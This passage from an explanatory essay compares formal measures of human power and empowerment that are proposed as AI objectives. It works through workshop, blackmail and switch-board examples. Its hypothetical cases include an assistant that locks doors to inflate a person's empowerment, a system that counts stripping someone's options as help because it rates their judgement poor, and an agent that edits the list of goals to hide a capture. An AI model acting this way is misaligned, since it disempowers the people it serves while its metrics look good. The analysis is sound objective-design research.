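which is zero when j picks among its actions at random and greatest when j is certain to take one of them. To credit an agent, they process everyone's actions one at a time in a random order. They record how much each action changes the peakedness of the agents whose turn is still to come, and average over many orders and steps.

They define the *instrumental empowerment* of agent i over agent j as the maximum mutual information between i's action and j's, which is close to transfer empowerment over actions. They also state that the credit equals the mutual information between the two actions if the new state reveals what i did. This can be true only on average, because the credit is sometimes negative and mutual information never is.

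In a foraging game, three agents had to surround an apple and pick it up together. When one moved into place below the apple, the others became more certain where to go and their expected reward rose. Certainty and expected reward also tended to rise together over 500 episodes. In a football simulation, shortly before one goal, teammates made the player with the ball more decisive, while opponents made that player less decisive.

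In a game of tag, by contrast, the prey became more certain what to do as the predators approached, because it had to run, but its expected reward fell. Selmonaj and colleagues conclude that a gain in certainty can signal either a good or a bad contribution. They could tell which it was from the agents' estimates of future reward, but they designed the method for cases without such estimates, where they suggest relying on knowledge of the task instead.

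In the workshop, suppose B usually picks among its four outcomes at random. Then A's machine takes most of the current, so B can make only a box or nothing, and B makes a box every day. B's peakedness rises from 0 to 2 bits, the maximum, so A gets full credit for a partial capture. A would get the same 2 bits for passing on a customer's order for a box, even though B could still make a stool or a shelf. Counting B's remaining options as well as its certainty would distinguish help from constraint here.

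### An adviser and a blackmailer

That check doesn't always work. Suppose B has to accept or refuse a contract every month. Half the contracts would earn B 10 and half would lose B 10, B can't tell which is which, and refusing is worth 0. Left alone, B decides by tossing a coin. In one case, a trusted adviser can recognise the good contracts, and B always follows the advice. In another, a blackmailer has the only copies of some letters whose publication would leave B 20 worse off. Each month the blackmailer demands whichever answer suits the blackmailer, which is equally likely to be acceptance or refusal, and B always obeys.

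The adviser and the blackmailer each have 1 bit of transfer empowerment over B's choice, and each would earn 1 bit of influence reward. B has 1 bit of plasticity towards either of them, and either makes B's decision 1 bit more certain.

The argument that messages are safe because listeners can ignore them doesn't distinguish the two either. B can ignore the blackmailer, but obeys because the message shows how to avoid losing 20. An agent in Harvest could send similar threats, backed by the beam that takes 50 points, though Jaques and colleagues describe none.

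Under Li and Dennis's measure, the blackmailer has more power over B than the adviser, because the blackmailer could make B lose 20 by publishing the letters and the adviser could make B lose 10 by lying. But this ranking depends on the stakes. An adviser on contracts worth 50 would have more power over B than this blackmailer.

Measuring the information that messages carry about the contract does not always distinguish advice from blackmail. The adviser's messages carry 1 bit, and the blackmailer's carry none. But if the blackmailer were a meddling relative who threatened B into accepting exactly the good contracts, the threats would carry the same information as the advice, and B would make the same choices and earn the same money as with the adviser.

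B's own options differ between the two cases, because B can ignore the adviser without penalty. But counting B's options doesn't reveal the threat. If the blackmailer demands that B accept the contract, B can accept and keep the letters private, or refuse and see them published. B had two possible outcomes before the threat and has two now, so B's empowerment is still 1 bit. If each outcome has an independent random reward, B's POWER is still 0.67. The loss appears only when we consider a particular goal, such as refusing the contract while keeping the letters private, which B could do before the threat but can't do now.

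## Having influence and being able to reach one's goals

The blackmailer's threat left B's empowerment and POWER unchanged, although B could no longer both refuse the contract and keep the letters private. A measure that counts the goals B can achieve, rather than the outcomes B can reach, could capture that loss.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a measure of human power on counts like this, which they want AI systems to use as an objective. The system would need a list of things that people might want and a model of how people behave when they want them. It would not have to find out what a person wants, which Heitzig and Potham regard as changeable and hard to identify. Since the list includes goals the person doesn't currently hold, options that B never uses still count, as they do in empowerment.

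### How likely someone is to reach a goal

A goal in this framework is a set of states, namely those in which the person would have what they want. A person's *goal-attainment capability* for goal g in state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if s belongs to g,

C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state outside g,

C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise.

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount rate, and E averages over what might happen next if the person pursues g. The result is the probability that the person reaches the goal, reduced a little for each step they take to get there. Suppose B has two days to make a shelf, and each day's attempt has a 50% chance of success. With γ = 0.9, B's capability on the second morning is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. On the first morning it is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 0.65.

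Empowerment and POWER both assume the best possible choice of actions, whereas capability depends on what the person would probably do. If B is in a storeroom with a combination lock, some sequence of digits opens the door, so B can get out according to empowerment and POWER. But if B doesn't know the code, B's capability for getting out is close to zero.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from six requirements. Capability should depend only on the probabilities of possible courses of events. It should be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, 1 once they have reached it, and less than 1 before that, because a goal can become pointless while the person waits. It should depend on the future only through the capabilities at the next step, and rise continuously as those rise. A possible next state that is equally likely in two situations should not affect how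 their capabilities compare. A standard theorem of decision theory then implies that capability is calculated by applying some increasing function to the next step's capabilities, averaging the results, and applying another increasing function to that average. The requirements don't determine either function. Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest pair and admit that the choice is pragmatic.

### From capabilities to power

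*Individual power* combines a person's capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ > 1.

The sum over goals in this formula follows from four requirements. Power should depend on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. More capability for any goal should mean more power. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations should not affect how they compare, and adding an impossible goal to the list should change nothing. The exponent ζ follows from two more requirements. Delaying every goal equally should not change which of two situations gives more power, so each goal's term must be a power of C. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power, so ζ must be greater than 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that power add up when a person is in two unconnected situations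 at once and each goal combines a goal from one with a goal from the other.

If a person is certain to reach whichever of k goals they choose, each term in the sum is 1 and their power is log₂ k. If B's list of goals consists of the four things that can stand on B's bench in the evening, and we leave out the discount, B's individual power equals B's empowerment in all four workshop cases.

Empowerment and individual power differ when there is noise. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses that have four different results. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the result always reveals the person's choice. With ζ = 2, individual power is 1 bit for the certain outcomes but log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits for the tosses, because the person can't rely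 on getting any particular result.

Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes at will, their power is log₂ k. If one outcome always happens regardless, it is 0. If all k outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, it is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which for ζ = 2 is −log₂ k, as though chance now held all the power that the person held in the first case. (Their full framework rules out negative values by requiring every state to belong to some goal, so that a person has always attained at least one. This argument sets that requirement aside, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do too.)

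The preference for reliability is open to doubt. If B has an even chance of getting a stool when B wants one, and an even chance of getting a box when B wants one, B's power over those two goals is −1 bit. If someone guarantees the box and rules out the stool, B's power rises to 0 bits, even though B is worse off if B wants a stool.

### When more options make a person weaker

Because capability depends on how people behave, giving someone more options can reduce their individual power. Suppose a person chooses from a menu of k options, each of which satisfies a different goal, and sometimes picks the wrong one. Heitzig and Potham use a common model of error in which the option the person wants has weight e^β and every other option has weight 1. A higher β means fewer mistakes. The person gets what they want with probability

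C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

so their power is log₂ k + ζ log₂ C. Another option adds to the first term and reduces the second. The two effects balance when e^β + k − 1 = ζk, which gives

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and ζ = 2 this is about 19.

| Options | Chance of getting the one wanted | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.60 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
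| 32 | 0.39 | 2.31 bits | 5.00 bits |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | −1.36 bits | 9.97 bits |

Empowerment is always higher for a longer menu, because channel capacity assumes that the person never picks the wrong option by mistake. Heitzig and Potham conclude that an AI system using their measure would avoid overwhelming people with choices. But the best menu under this formula has 19 options, which is still rather overwhelming, since the person gets the one they want only about half the time. With ζ = 3, the best menu has 9 or 10 options, and the person succeeds about 70% of the time.

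The best menu length also depends heavily on β, rising from about 2 options at β = 1 to about 147 at β = 5. In the model, every wrong option is equally tempting, however long the menu, and there are no headings or search box.

An AI system that rates someone's judgement as poor could therefore count a capture as help. If β is 1, B's individual power is −0.15 bits with four options and 0.10 bits with two, so taking away half of B's options would count as a small benefit. Whether B really benefits depends on whether the estimate of B's β is right.

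### Four quantities in order

Individual power and empowerment are both in bits, but they measure different things. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect them through a third quantity. Imagine an observer who knows the list of N goals, doesn't know which of them a person holds, and considers them all equally likely. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the person's goal and the whole course of events. It is the number of bits that the observer learns about the goal, on average, by watching what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

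attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Closed-loop empowerment is the most information that any behaviour could carry from the person's actions into the course of events. The directed information is the amount that the person's actual behaviour carries, so it can't exceed empowerment. Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Goal revelation and directed information are equal if the goal completely determines how the person acts in each situation. If the person acts partly at random, the random part counts towards the directed information but reveals nothing about the goal.

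The *attainment floor* is the least goal revelation that a given individual power guarantees. It requires a list on which no course of events satisfies two goals. The observer can then guess that the person wanted whatever they got. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, and an observer who guesses right that often must have learned a certain minimum about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives the minimum as

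log₂ N − h₂(ε) − ε log₂(N − 1), where ε = 1 − 2^I / N.

With ζ = 1 and no discounting, ε is the person's average chance of failure. The floor is zero if ε is as high as it would be under blind guessing. Otherwise, the floor rises with individual power, and it equals log₂ N when the person is certain to reach every goal.

In the workshop, suppose B is equally likely to want each of the four outcomes and leaves the bench bare if the outcome B wants is impossible.

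| Case | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Partial capture | 0.21 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Capture | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the partial capture, an observer who sees a box knows that B wanted a box, but an observer who sees a bare bench can't tell whether B wanted a stool, a shelf or nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this *aliasing*, where different goals lead to the same behaviour. Revelation can also fall short because of what they call *ambiguity*, where different behaviours lead to the same result, as sometimes happens when the wiring is unreliable.

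Individual power, which is not one of the four quantities, can be higher than empowerment. The lamp switch that fails one time in ten gives a person 0.53 bits of empowerment. If the goals are to have the lamp on and to have it off, it gives them log₂(2 × 0.9) = 0.85 bits of individual power with ζ = 1. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with ζ = 1, individual power is at least as high as empowerment in any single choice where every outcome is a goal and the person makes no mistakes. The floor calculated from the 0.85 bits is 0.53 bits, so for this lamp all four quantities in the chain are equal.

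### Nine bits and nowhere to go

A high value for one of these quantities does not guarantee a high value for the ones below it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with the example of a person in a hall with four rooms off it. Each goal on the list is to enter one of the rooms. There is also a board with seven switches, which do nothing except change position. In each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait. An assistant can either make the switches work and lock the doors, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

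If the switches work, the person has eight distinguishable moves at every step, since they can flip one of the seven or leave them all alone. That gives 8³ = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps and then stay there, or never leave the hall, which gives 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits.

An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore lock the doors. When the person tries a door, nothing happens, so their capability is 0 for every goal and an observer learns nothing about which room they wanted. With the doors open, their capability is 1 for every goal and goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. Adding switches or steps can make the difference in empowerment as large as we like. For example, a board with 100 switches gives nearly 20 bits.

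The problem remains if we count only the possible states after three steps, as in the original definition of empowerment, instead of whole courses of events. The board can then be in 64 arrangements (6 bits) and the person can be in 5 places (2.32 bits). POWER has the same problem if every final arrangement has its own independent reward between 0 and 1, since the person then has a POWER of 0.98 with the switches and 0.83 with the doors.

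The example is artificial, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the imbalance behind it is common. Any detailed environment has far more states than people have goals, because people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. Empowerment can also keep growing as the horizon lengthens, whereas a person pursuing one of N goals never needs more than log₂ N bits.

### Getting the opposite of what you want

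Goal revelation would have shown that the board was useless, but it has a limitation too. Suppose a person is equally likely to want either of two things, and an interface delivers the right one nine times in ten. When it fails, the result looks the same whichever one the person wanted. An observer learns the goal completely when the interface works and nothing when it fails, so revelation is 0.9 bits. The person's capability is 0.9 for each goal, and the floor is 0.53 bits.

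Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that the interface delivers the other thing nine times in ten. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want, so their capability is 0 for both goals and the floor falls to 0. The same happens with any number of goals if pursuing each goal now leads to what pursuing a different one used to, provided that pursuing one goal never produced another by accident before the swap. So no measure that ignores which outcome belongs to which goal can guarantee that people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that Siddharth Reddy and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that scrambling an interface's keys doesn't change how much information a user's commands carry about the next state.

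The person in this example keeps pressing the same button. Someone who noticed the swap would press the other one and get what they wanted nine times in ten, so the 0.9 bits would fairly measure what the interface offers them. Capability would also recover if the model of the person's behaviour included this adjustment. The example is more worrying if the person has only one chance, or if an assistant finds out what they want each time and delivers something else.

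### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, which were not designed to separate them. Each environment had 50 states, for 50,000 in total. In each state, a person had eight actions that led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The four quantities were in the right order in every state, but the theorem guarantees this, so it is mainly a check on the calculation.

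| Measures | Pairs of states ranked the same way | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 88% | 57.8% |
| Revelation and floor | 81% | 41.8% |

(The first column converts their rank correlations of 0.751 and 0.619 into the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order.) Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time, so the agreement about the best state is more impressive than the coin flip Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to. When the measures had different best states, both states usually ranked highly on both measures. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation.

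Empowerment and goal revelation agreed less as the environments got bigger. Their rank correlation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the simulation also favours agreement, because it has no useless outcomes and nobody has switched which actions lead to which outcomes. The simulation suggests that empowerment is a reasonable stand-in for goal revelation when everything a person can affect is something they might want.

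### Paying for a capture with light switches

A useless board also gives A an easy way to hide a capture. Suppose A's machine takes all the current, and A gives B a small battery-powered panel with two lights that B can switch on and off. B's bench stays empty, but the lights have four possible arrangements, so B again has 2 bits of empowerment, while A has 5. The harmless expansion produced the same two figures, so no formula that uses only A's and B's empowerment can distinguish the two cases.

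| Case | B's empowerment | B's individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless expansion | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Capture | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Capture, with two lights for B | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Capture, with five lights for B | 5 bits | 0 bits |

With five lights, B has as much empowerment as A but still can't make a stool. B's individual power stays at 0 bits because the list of things B might want contains only the four possible states of the bench, and B can still reach only one of them, a bare bench. So the measure detects this capture, but only because somebody decided to leave patterns of lights off the list.

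### Who writes the list of goals

If A can add the four arrangements of the lights to B's list of goals, the capture looks like a gain for B. B can now reach five goals (a bare bench and the four arrangements), which raises B's power from 2 bits before the machine arrived to 2.32 bits. A can also shorten the list. If A removes the stool and the shelf from it, B has 1 bit both before and after a partial capture. Because impossible goals add nothing to the sum, B's score after a capture doesn't show that any goals were lost. Comparing it with an earlier score reveals the loss only if both scores use the same list and that list includes the lost goals.

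Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what large language models have already learned about the goals people generally have, which would avoid collecting data about individuals. But they warn that the choice of goals could go wrong in a "convenient" way and lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

A list made in good faith can also divide some goals more finely than others. Suppose B can finish a box by hand in 29 ways, and the list counts each finish as a separate goal. With the stool, the shelf and the bare bench, that makes 32 goals, so B starts with 5 bits. A partial capture that leaves B only boxes or a bare bench leaves 30 goals, or 4.91 bits. B has lost the stool and the shelf, as before, but the measured loss is 0.09 bits instead of 1.

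Broad goals cause a different problem. Someone might want "any piece of furniture" or "anything but a box". The four outcomes make 15 such goals, counting the four single outcomes. Before the capture, B can reach all 15, for 3.91 bits. Afterwards, B's bench is bare whatever B does, but a bare bench satisfies 8 of the 15 goals, so B still gets 3 bits despite having no influence over whether those goals are met. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues correct for this with a second lower bound for overlapping goals, which compares how often a person satisfies the goal they are pursuing with how often the same outcomes would satisfy a random goal. After the capture, both figures are 8 in 15 for B, so the bound is zero.

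Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals can be broader or more finely divided than others, and that this allows both distortion and manipulation. In their 2026 paper, they propose making every possible state a goal or, where different paths can lead to the same state, every possible continuation of events, so that nobody chooses the list of goals. Power then depends only on the model of the world. But this brings back the problem with the switches. With no discounting and no mistakes, the person in the hall would have 9.19 bits of individual power with the switch board and 4 bits with the open doors. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham had rejected single states as goals in complex environments because they are too specific and the resulting list would behave badly when someone refined the model of the world.

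They also suggest a middle way, in which the AI system forms beliefs about what a person wants and gives likely goals more weight. The 29 finishes could then share the weight of one box. But someone has to choose the initial beliefs and how fast they change, just as someone has to choose the distribution of rewards for POWER. If the system watched B make stools every day, it would soon give shelves little weight, and A could take them away with little change in the measure.

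In the blackmail case, too, the measured loss of power depends on which goals are listed. If the only two goals are accepting and refusing while the letters stay private, B's power falls from 1 bit to 0 when the blackmailer demands acceptance. If the list also includes accepting and refusing with the letters published, B can reach two of the four goals both before and after the threat, so B's power stays at 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some goal, so a designer cannot leave out published letters altogether, but could cover them with broad goals such as "refuse, whatever happens to the letters". If we add that goal and the matching one for acceptance to the original two, B's power falls from 2 bits to 1.58, a smaller loss than with the original two alone.

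Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, revelation or individual power is a safe objective for an AI system. They warn that a system maximising individual power could manipulate the choice of goals, and leave the analysis of this problem and a proposed repair to a companion manuscript. One precaution is to fix the list of goals before A acts and prevent A from changing it. This would stop A from adding the lights or deleting the shelf, but it would not help B if the original list already had 29 kinds of box.

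## Adding up power across a population

Each of these measures gives one number for A and another for B. Anyone who wants to know whether the workshop as a whole gains from A's machine has to combine them, and the answer depends on how. Four methods give these results, all in bits:

| Case | A and B | Sum | Minimum | Joint capacity | Aggregate power (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
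| Harmless expansion | 5 and 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 1.83 |
| Partial capture | 5 and 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.91 |
| Capture | 5 and 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | −0.04 |

### The sum and the minimum

The sum rises in all three cases with the machine, even when B can no longer make anything. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this sum "joint empowerment" in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* and try it as an assistant's objective in grid worlds. The sum depends partly on how the options are distributed, because bits are logarithms and adding them amounts to multiplying the numbers of outcomes. In the capture, B's outcomes fall by a factor of 4 and A's rise by a factor of 8, so the product doubles. If A's machine could make only 15 pieces, A would have 16 outcomes and the sum would stay at 4 bits. B loses everything either way, so whether the capture counts as progress by this measure depends only on the size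 of A's machine.

The sum can also count the same choice twice. If both people habitually leave the lamp's two switches alone, each has 1 bit of empowerment, so the sum is 2 bits even though the lamp has only two states.

The minimum measures a group's power by that of its weakest member. It falls in both captures, but the generator doesn't raise it, since B still has 2 bits. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, discuss the same choice for benefits such as well-being. Adding up benefits gives no priority to people who are worse off, while *leximin* gives them absolute priority. It compares the worst off first, then the second worst off if the worst off are level, and so on. Leximin ranks the four workshop cases sensibly, with the harmless expansion first, the original workshop second and the full capture last. But after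 the harmless expansion, it would also justify cutting A from 5 bits to barely more than 2 for the slightest gain to B.

We could instead keep the sum and subtract a penalty for inequality. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes such formulas for welfare, including one that subtracts a measure of inequality, multiplied by the number of people, from the total. For the two joiners, let the penalty be c times the gap between them. The four scores, in table order, are then 4, 7 − 3c, 6 − 4c and 5 − 5c. If c is between ½ and 1, both captures score below the original workshop and the harmless expansion scores above it. If c is greater than 1, the harmless expansion also scores below the original workshop, so breaking A's machine would count as an improvement even though B would gain nothing.

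### Everyone as one controller

Joint capacity treats A and B as one controller. Before the machine arrives, the two benches can end the day in 4 × 4 = 16 arrangements, or 4 bits. With the machine running off the shared circuit all day, there are 32 × 1 = 32 arrangements, or 5 bits. If the controller can also leave the machine off, B's tools work on days when it is off, and the total rises to 44 arrangements, or 5.46 bits, assuming the machine's 31 pieces include the original three. A new machine that someone can switch off never lowers joint capacity, however much current it takes.

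Joint capacity depends on which arrangements are possible, but not on who chooses them. Suppose A fits B's tools with a remote control and locks B out of the workshop. The benches can still end up in the same 16 arrangements, so joint capacity stays at 4 bits even though A now makes every decision.

Joint capacity is still useful for measuring what a group could do if it acted as a single agent. It counts the lamp's single bit once, and it includes results that people can achieve only by coordinating. The separate channels in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* show who has which options, but don't determine how to combine them.

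### Aggregate power

Heitzig and Potham want a measure that gives most weight to those who have least, without ignoring everyone else. If I_h is the individual power of person h, *aggregate power* is

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h).

The parameter ξ is positive and sets how strongly the measure favours people with little power. When ξ = 1, someone who can be sure of reaching any of k goals has log₂ k bits and contributes 1/k to the sum. Before the machine, the sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so P is 1. In the capture, the sum is 1/32 + 1, so P is slightly below 0.

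Electrical resistances in parallel combine in the same way, and the combined resistance is always less than the smallest one. Similarly, with ξ = 1 and two people, P is always below the weaker person's power, but by at most 1 bit. A's generator therefore raises P somewhat, but P can't reach 2 bits while B's power is only 2 bits, however many pieces A can make.

The protection this gives B depends on ξ. In the workshop, the full capture would raise P if ξ were below about 0.24, and the partial capture would raise it if ξ were below about 0.88. At ξ = 1, if two people start with equal power and one loses half their options, no gain for the other can make up for it. Smaller losses can still be traded. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham work out that taking one of k options from someone can be offset by giving two more to another person who has k, or five more to a person who has 2k. (This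 requires k to be at least 4 in the first case and at least 15 in the second.)

### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from several requirements. P should depend only on individual powers (*individualism*) and not on who has which (*anonymity*). It should change continuously and rise whenever anyone's power rises. If someone has the same power in two situations, that person's level of power should not affect which situation ranks higher (*independence*). These requirements and disempowerment focus, explained below, together imply that P is an increasing function of a sum Σ f(I_h), with the same f for everyone.

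*Delay invariance* requires that the ranking of situations stay the same if every goal takes everyone longer to reach, so that all capabilities shrink by the same factor. Such a delay lowers everyone's I by the same number of bits. Apart from constants, only three shapes of f meet this requirement: a straight line, a growing exponential 2^(ξI), and −2^(−ξI), which rises towards zero and levels off.

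Three further requirements bear on the choice between these shapes:

- *Inequality aversion*: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as their order isn't reversed.
- *Limited trade-off*: some losses to one person are too large for any gain to a second, equally powerful person to offset.
- *Disempowerment focus*: adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged.

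Disempowerment focus is enough to select the shape that levels off, though Heitzig and Potham use either inequality aversion or limited trade-off for this. If a person with unlimited power adds nothing, f must approach zero as power grows, which rules out a straight line and a growing exponential. So someone who accepts disempowerment focus but rejects the other two conditions still gets the same formula.

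The outer logarithm comes from a final requirement that one person's power should add up across unconnected situations. It affects the scale of P but not the ranking.

The plain sum meets every requirement on the list except those three, so the choice between the sum and aggregate power depends on them. The minimum fails a different requirement, because it doesn't always rise when someone's power rises, and joint capacity violates individualism.

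### What a critic could refuse

When power is measured in bits, inequality aversion can favor a transfer that takes far more outcomes from one agent than it gives to another. After the harmless expansion, moving one bit from A to B would raise P from 1.83 to 2.42, even though A would lose 16 of its 32 outcomes and B would gain only 4. Someone who cares about the total number of options could reasonably call this a waste.

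Limited trade-off is easier to accept because it requires only that some losses be too large for any gain to offset. Rejecting it means holding that a large enough gain for one person can justify any loss to another. People who want to add up benefits hold this view, but it is awkward for anyone worried about capture.

Disempowerment focus looks odd if the worry is that one person could dominate the others. If an all-powerful stranger moves into the workshop and leaves A and B alone, P does not change. Heitzig and Potham could answer that any harm the stranger is likely to do would lower A's or B's individual power. This answer works for harm that the model of the stranger's behaviour predicts, but A and B may also object to being at the stranger's mercy. Heitzig and Potham say that they have not investigated people's ability to influence each other's capability and power.

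Under delay invariance, only differences in bits can matter, so a person's loss from 2 options to 1 when everyone else has 2 counts the same as a loss from 2,048 to 1,024 when everyone else has 2,048. Anyone who thinks a person's last choice deserves special protection should reject delay invariance.

Independence rules out a concern with the overall pattern of inequality. On Heitzig and Potham's formula, whether a trade-off between A's power and B's is an improvement can't depend on how much power their neighbours have. Egalitarian theories, by contrast, can depend on the whole distribution, as *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* points out.

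Anonymity is hard to object to in a measure of fairness, but it means that some captures don't change P. Suppose B owns the machine and the generator, so B has 5 bits and A has 2. If A steals both, A has 5 bits and B has 2. B has lost 3 bits to A, but P is still 1.83, and the sum and the minimum don't change either. All three measures describe how power is distributed, so to detect the theft, we would have to compare each person's power with what that person would otherwise have had.

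### One person against many

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. If someone's power falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to any one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for it. Their 2026 paper extends this to several others. If k other people start with 1 bit each, no gain to them can offset the loss as long as

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

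This is because the loss adds 1 − 2^(−ξ) to the sum inside the logarithm, while the others' gains can remove at most k · 2^(−ξ). Each of the k others contributes only 2^(−ξ) to the sum at the start.

With ξ = 1, the guarantee covers only k = 1. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so P = −log₂ 1.5 ≈ −0.58. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3, the sum becomes 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25 and P rises to about −0.32. The change therefore counts as an improvement, although one person has lost all choice. The same would happen if the other two rose to any level above 2 bits.

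The protection gets weaker as the crowd grows. If a million others start at 1 bit, an extra 1.5 millionths of a bit for each of them is enough to outweigh one person's loss of all choice. To protect one person against any gain to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. (This is arithmetic from the corollary, not a value that Heitzig and Potham recommend.)

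| Others to be outweighed | Smallest ξ that protects one person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.7 |
| 1 million | 19.9 |
| 8 billion | 32.9 |

Such a high value has a serious drawback. Each additional bit of power divides a person's weight in small trades by 2^ξ. So if ξ is high enough to keep one person's last bit from being sacrificed for k others, a small gain to one person also outweighs an equally small loss to each of k people who have one bit more than that person.

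These sacrifices can be very large. Suppose ξ = 33, one person has 1 bit, and eight billion people have 10 bits each, or about a thousand options. Raising the one person's power by a thousandth of a bit would justify reducing everyone else to 2.2 bits, or fewer than five options. Measurement errors also matter more. If we overestimate someone's power by a tenth of a bit, we divide their weight by about ten.

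*The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) proves that this dilemma is general. If a ranking never lets tiny gains to any number of well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off, and copying the whole population doesn't change the ranking (*replication invariance*), then it must give full priority to the worst off, even when a tiny gain to them costs arbitrarily many well-off people a great deal. Aggregate power satisfies replication invariance, because copying everyone multiplies the sum for each situation by the same number. So at any finite ξ, tiny gains to a large enough crowd outweigh a large loss to the weakest person. As ξ rises, the required crowd grows, and the ranking of any two given situations eventually agrees with leximin.

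Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their level of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But we usually expect a right to hold however many people would gain from violating it, and no fixed ξ guarantees that. A separate rule that nobody may fall below 1 bit would protect the right more directly, without giving the worst off such extreme weight in every other comparison. However, this rule gives no guidance when every option leaves someone below 1 bit.

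### Dividing a resource

Captures in the workshop are about electricity, so it is worth asking how P would divide a limited supply. Suppose two people share M units of some resource, and m units give either of them f(m) bits. Maximising P means making 2^(−ξf(m)) + 2^(−ξf(M−m)) as small as possible. Heitzig and Potham note that this generally favours an equal split unless f is so convex that the curve 2^(−ξf(m)) is no longer convex. Differentiating the curve twice shows that it is convex where

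ξ · ln 2 · f′(m)² > f″(m).

If each unit of the resource adds as much power as the one before, or less, f″ is zero or negative. The condition then holds for every ξ, as long as more of the resource always gives more power. Heitzig and Potham suggest that money might fit this case if people can use it to pay others to make independent choices on their behalf.

The condition can fail when each unit makes the next more useful. With f(m) = m² and ξ = 1, for example, it fails for m below about 0.85. If two people share M = 1 equally, each has ¼ bit and P is −0.75, while if one person gets everything, they have 1 bit, the other has 0 bits, and P is −0.58. With M = 3, equal shares give each person 2.25 bits and P is 1.25, while giving everything to one person leaves P at about 0. Favoring equal shares only when M is large enough seems sensible for a resource like electricity. If half the current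 isn't enough to start anyone's tools, splitting it equally wastes it, but once there is enough for both people to work, they should share.

The condition has to hold for every possible share, not just the equal one. With M = 1.8, each equal share is 0.9, which satisfies the condition, and the equal split gives a higher P than any slightly unequal one. But P is even higher if one person gets everything (−0.15, against −0.19 for the equal split).

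People may also differ in how much they need. Suppose A needs one unit for each bit, B needs two, and there are six units to divide.

| Rule | Units for A and B | Power of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 bits |
| Highest P, with ξ = 1 | 2.67 and 3.33 | 2.67 and 1.67 bits |
| Highest minimum | 2 and 4 | 2 and 2 bits |

Under aggregate power, B gets more than half of the supply but still ends up 1 bit behind A. In general, the gap in this example is 1/ξ bits as long as the supply is large enough to give both people a share, so a higher ξ brings the result closer to equal power.

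### Good years, bad luck and taking turns

P describes one moment. Heitzig and Potham extend it to the future with

L = −log₂ E[(Σ_u γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−η·P(s_u)))^ρ],

where t is the present and u runs over the present and later times. The discount factor γ_r sets how much later power counts, η sets the aversion to uneven power over time, and ρ sets the aversion to uncertainty. E averages over possible courses of events. With η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, two years at P = 1 are better than one year at 0 and one at 2, because the sum is 1 instead of 1.25. A guaranteed 1 is also better than a coin toss between 0 and 2.

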